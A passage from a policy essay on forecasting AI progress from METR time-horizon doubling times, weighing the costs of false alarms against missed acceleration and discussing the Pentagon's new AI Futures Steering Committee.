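| Doubling time | From 16 hours | From 40 hours | Left when METR published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | about 660 days | about 400 days | about 330 days |
| 131 days | about 440 days | about 270 days | about 190 days |
| 110 days | about 370 days | about 230 days | about 150 days |
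| 89 days | about 300 days | about 180 days | about 110 days |

The starting point matters about as much as the rate. Someone who assumes the fastest rate but starts from the old figure expects to have more time than someone who starts from the new figure and assumes a doubling time of 131 days. At the faster rates, waiting for METR's results takes at least a third of the available time.

Acceleration makes little difference over such a short distance. If the doubling time starts at 110 days and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, models reach a month of work only about 12 days sooner. For a year of work, which is 5.6 doublings away, the same acceleration brings the date forward by about 130 days. An official planning for next summer mainly needs to know how capable models are today and how fast they are improving now. Whether the rate is rising matters far more to someone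 planning for 2028 or later.

The table does not predict when AI will become dangerous, because nobody has shown that any particular threat begins at 167 hours. A model with a long horizon on tidy software tasks may still be unable to run a long operation in the real world. If the true starting point is 20 hours instead of 40, every figure in the last two columns grows by one doubling time. An attacker would also need access to the model. If the attacker had to wait for an open-weight equivalent, defenders would have another four to six months, assuming open-weight models stay as far behind as they are now.

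### The cost of each mistake

A government can react to an acceleration in AI progress that isn't happening, or miss a real one. If it reacts needlessly, it may spend money on the wrong defences, keep useful models from doctors and engineers, and write rules that are hard to repeal. A rival may take its emergency measures as a sign that a serious AI race has begun, and people may ignore the next warning. If it misses a real acceleration, its agencies run out of time to repair systems, and some of the harm is permanent, because no government can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

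Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm and M the cost of failing to act on a true one. A measure is worth taking if the probability p that the acceleration is real satisfies

p > F / (F + M).

If missing an acceleration in AI progress would do four times as much harm as a false alarm, the government should act once the probability of acceleration is above 20%. That threshold rises to 80% if a false alarm would do four times as much harm as a miss.

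Overconfidence can lead to both mistakes. An official who gives the acceleration a 10% chance will reject the first measure, but statements that officials in Friedman's study rated at 10% were true 32% of the time. An official who gives it a 90% chance will approve the second, but statements rated at 90% were true only 57% of the time.

The harm from acting on a false alarm and the harm from missing real acceleration differ from one measure to the next, so a government does not need a single answer on whether AI is accelerating. Requiring companies to report incidents costs little and is easy to reverse, which justifies it even if acceleration is fairly unlikely. Capping the size of training runs would be expensive if the alarm were false, so a government would want much stronger evidence first. An official can therefore support mandatory reporting and oppose a cap without being inconsistent.

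### Who has to judge the pace

In the annual defence act that became law on 18 December 2025, Congress required the Pentagon to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, made up of what DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls "top brass". Lawfare lists the committee's tasks as forecasting AI development, assessing adversaries' trajectories, analysing threats, and planning for advanced systems such as artificial general intelligence. The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to establish the committee. Its members must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

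With a doubling time of 110 days, the tasks that models can complete get about 1.8 times as long between quarterly meetings. When the act became law, the longest horizon METR had published was 2 hours 53 minutes. The next day, METR added Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of more than five hours on METR's current scale.

The committee also has to judge models that it can't test. American companies can show the Pentagon their unreleased systems, but Chinese companies won't, so officials have to infer Chinese progress from published models, chip supplies and espionage. Estimates of how fast an adversary is progressing will therefore be even less certain than METR's estimate for Anthropic, which drew on internal data.

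The president's science advisers are also working on the risk study that the Super Intelligence Force commissioned, but they could cover all its reported subjects without estimating how fast AI is improving, so the Pentagon committee's forecast matters more. If the committee's January report includes a few dated forecasts with probabilities, such as the length of the tasks that the best public model will be able to complete by the end of 2027, Congress will be able to check how well the Pentagon judges the pace of AI progress.
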